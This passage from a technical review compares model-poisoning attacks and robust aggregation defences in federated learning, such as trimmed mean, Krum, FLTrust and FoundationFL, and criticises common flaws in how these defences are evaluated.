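Plain averaging fell to 10% accuracy or less on all four datasets in the main comparison. Mouri and colleagues therefore reject the conclusion, which they attribute to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022), that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems.

The two papers assume different attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues objected to the high shares of malicious clients in earlier experiments. They also argued, according to Mouri and colleagues, that attackers who must coordinate many devices face high costs and risk detection. In a system with a million phones, a 20% malicious share means 200,000 compromised devices.

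Mouri and colleagues answer that malware could infect many phones and act on each one separately, so the attacker would not need to coordinate them. The real malware campaigns they cite show that malware can spread widely and stay hidden, but not that it has ever reached a fifth of the participants in one federated system.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) instead assume that the attacker registers fake clients and so doesn't need to compromise any phones. Mouri and colleagues object that a server that verifies its clients may detect fake ones. The dispute is largely about how an operator admits clients, so accuracy tests with 20% malicious clients cannot settle it.

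Plain averaging can be unsafe even when few clients are malicious, because one client that can send any vector controls the mean. Suppose 1,000 of a million clients are malicious and the server draws 100 at random per round. At least one malicious client then takes part in about 9.5% of rounds, or about 48 rounds in a run of 500. Plain averaging is reasonable only if those clients cannot send extreme updates. Norm bounding comes close to preventing such updates by limiting the length of every update.

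Some evidence suggests that a robust rule can do worse than plain averaging. In a test on MNIST by Fang and colleagues, each client had only four of the ten digits. Under the worst of six untargeted attacks, the error was 27% with plain averaging, 42% with the trimmed mean and 58% with the median. With FoundationFL, the error was only 9% using the trimmed mean and 11% using the median. The result for plain averaging is hard to interpret, because random noise raised its error to 90% in their main MNIST test but only to 9% in this one, and heterogeneity does not obviously explain the difference.

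They also simulated what they call a production system, with 1,000 clients, drawing 300 in each round. Under untargeted attacks, plain averaging had an error of up to 75%, the median up to 38%, and FoundationFL with the median up to 7%. But they again assumed that 20% of the clients were malicious, which is in dispute. They cite Shejwalkar and colleagues when dismissing a malicious share of 50% as impractical.

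### Letting clean data choose the rule

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, use clean data to choose between aggregation rules instead of judging single updates. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It runs several rules on the same updates, including centred clipping, DnC, Krum, the median, SignGuard and the trimmed mean.
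2. It applies each result to the global model, which gives one trial model per rule.
3. It measures the loss of each trial model on a small evaluation dataset, normally 100 examples, and keeps the model with the lowest loss.

Tests of this hybrid defence used 30 clients, the Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and HAR datasets, and five untargeted attacks. No single rule did best in every test. Centred clipping, DnC and SignGuard sometimes did worse than the much older median and trimmed mean. The hybrid was not always the best either, but it had the highest average accuracy over the attacks and avoided collapses in accuracy. It often selected Krum on HAR and centred clipping on the two image datasets.

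Centred clipping did badly under two of the attacks when the server used it in every round, so a rule that is useful in some rounds is not always a good choice for the whole run.

Increasing the evaluation dataset from 10 to 100 examples helped in some cases, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 helped little. With only 10 examples, the hybrid sometimes did worse than a server that picked a rule at random. Sampling error could explain these results. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 13 percentage points with 10 examples, 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000.

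Yue and colleagues describe a server that does not know the number of malicious clients, but they classify DnC, Krum and the trimmed mean as requiring that number. A server could instead run the trimmed mean with several values of f̂ and choose among the results by their loss on the evaluation data. Jain and colleagues search over assumed levels in a similar way, but their search uses error bounds that a server cannot know rather than measured losses. Backdoors could still get through, as with other tests of the loss.

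The comparison leaves out FLTrust and similar methods, so it is unclear whether 100 clean examples help more when used to select a rule or to weight the updates. Yue and colleagues doubt that a reference gradient remains reliable when clients' data are heterogeneous. The hybrid is also slower, taking 1.2 seconds per aggregation on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.3 for Krum, although the server could run the rules in parallel.

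### What makes a comparison unfair

Researchers often give competing rules the true number of malicious clients. Fang and colleagues do this by default for the trimmed mean, and Ergisi and colleagues do it for the rules they compare with ProDiGy. This favours the competing rules, so it is more convincing when the new method outperforms them. But it doesn't show what an operator with only a rough estimate of that number should do.

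Fang and colleagues tested an overestimate of the number of malicious clients only with FoundationFL. The plain trimmed mean might also have improved if they had given it the same overestimate. Supplying the true number favours the new method when that method uses it, as in the tests of FedRA and LiD-FL.

A second fault is tuning a defence's settings on its results under the attack. Yue and colleagues tried different parameters for every defence and published the best accuracy. Suppose that with a small clipping radius, a rule reaches 80% accuracy under one attack and 40% under another, and that a large radius reverses these results. Researchers who choose the radius separately for each attack will report 80% for both. An operator has to fix the radius beforehand and would average 60% across the two attacks.

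The tests of Average-rKrum left out the case without attackers, so they don't show how much accuracy the defence loses when there is no attack. Mouri, Fang and their colleagues do include this case, but results without attackers are not very informative when data is evenly distributed, because setting f̂ too high reduces accuracy far more when clients' data differ.

Many experiments also have the same malicious share in every round. The hybrid study includes all 30 clients in each round, and Fang and colleagues' tests include all clients by default. Even when clients are selected at random, the malicious share may vary little if the draw is large. With 20% malicious clients in a large population, the share in one round has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for a draw of 20 and 4 for a draw of 100. It is about 2 in the simulated production system, which draws 300 of 1,000 clients.

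The choice of dataset can reverse the ranking of defences. On CIFAR-10, SignGuard reached 55% under the worst attack tested by Mouri et al., ahead of the median at 44%. On MNIST, SignGuard fell to 14%, while the median reached 80%. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which dominate the field, all consist of images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. The studies by Mouri et al., Fang et al. and Yue et al. each add sensor or purchase data, but none trains a language model.

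Researchers may also test something other than the published defence. Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as a rule that removes updates whose distance from the global model exceeds an adaptive threshold, but the published FLAME clusters the models by cosine distance. If their code matches their description, the poor results in the table are for a different rule. Shared software would reduce this problem. *ByzFL* (2025) presents a library of robust rules, simulated attacks and preparatory steps such as nearest-neighbour mixing, which researchers can use to test defences under the same conditions.

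### Attacks designed with a defence in mind

A defence can do well against some attacks and still fail against one designed for it. In tests on MNIST by Fang and colleagues, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, Krum had an error of 10% or 11% under five untargeted attacks and 90% under the one designed to defeat Krum. FLAME's error was at most 17% in the same tests. Mouri and colleagues also tested on MNIST with 20 of 100 clients malicious, and their attack cut the accuracy of their version of FLAME to 14%.

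Several studies have tested attacks that take defences into account:

- Xie and colleagues report that their attack, PoisonedFL, defeated eight defences on five datasets, in many cases reducing the model to random guessing, and that it also overcame a new defence tailored to it.
- Yue and colleagues report that their new attack lowered accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with existing attacks, even though the server used the hybrid defence.
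- Mouri and colleagues report that their attack seriously damaged models under every defence except FLTrust in most settings, without any knowledge of the rule in use.
- Fang and colleagues report errors of at most 6% for FoundationFL on MNIST under two attacks that they call adaptive.

The last result is weaker than it sounds because both adaptive attacks predate FoundationFL by about five years, so they can't have been designed to exploit its copied updates. Both come from the 2019 paper that introduced "A Little Is Enough".

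The results for FLTrust conflict. Xie and colleagues say PoisonedFL defeats eight defences, including FLTrust, yet FLTrust lost at most about 7 points under PoisonedFL in the tests by Mouri and colleagues. Training length may partly explain the difference. PoisonedFL builds up its effect over many rounds, and Mouri and colleagues trained on MNIST for only 275, while the MNIST runs that Xie and colleagues describe lasted more than 2,000. Mouri and colleagues also suggest that PoisonedFL is sensitive to its settings. FLTrust's good record is well supported only for short training until someone tests it against PoisonedFL in long runs with both sets of settings.

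Theorems about robust rules do not rule out such failures. Most bound how far attackers can move the model's parameters or how large the remaining gradient can be. Xie and colleagues point out that a bounded change in the parameters can still cause a large change in the error rate, and that the theorems' assumptions often do not hold in practice.

Raynal and Troncoso (2025) prove in *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that the two most common forms of robust aggregation cannot remove the risk of harmful manipulation without also preventing clients from learning from each other. In their experiments, attackers caused wrong medical diagnoses and made self-driving cars miss turns despite robust aggregation. They conclude that these forms of aggregation are unsuitable where an error can injure someone.
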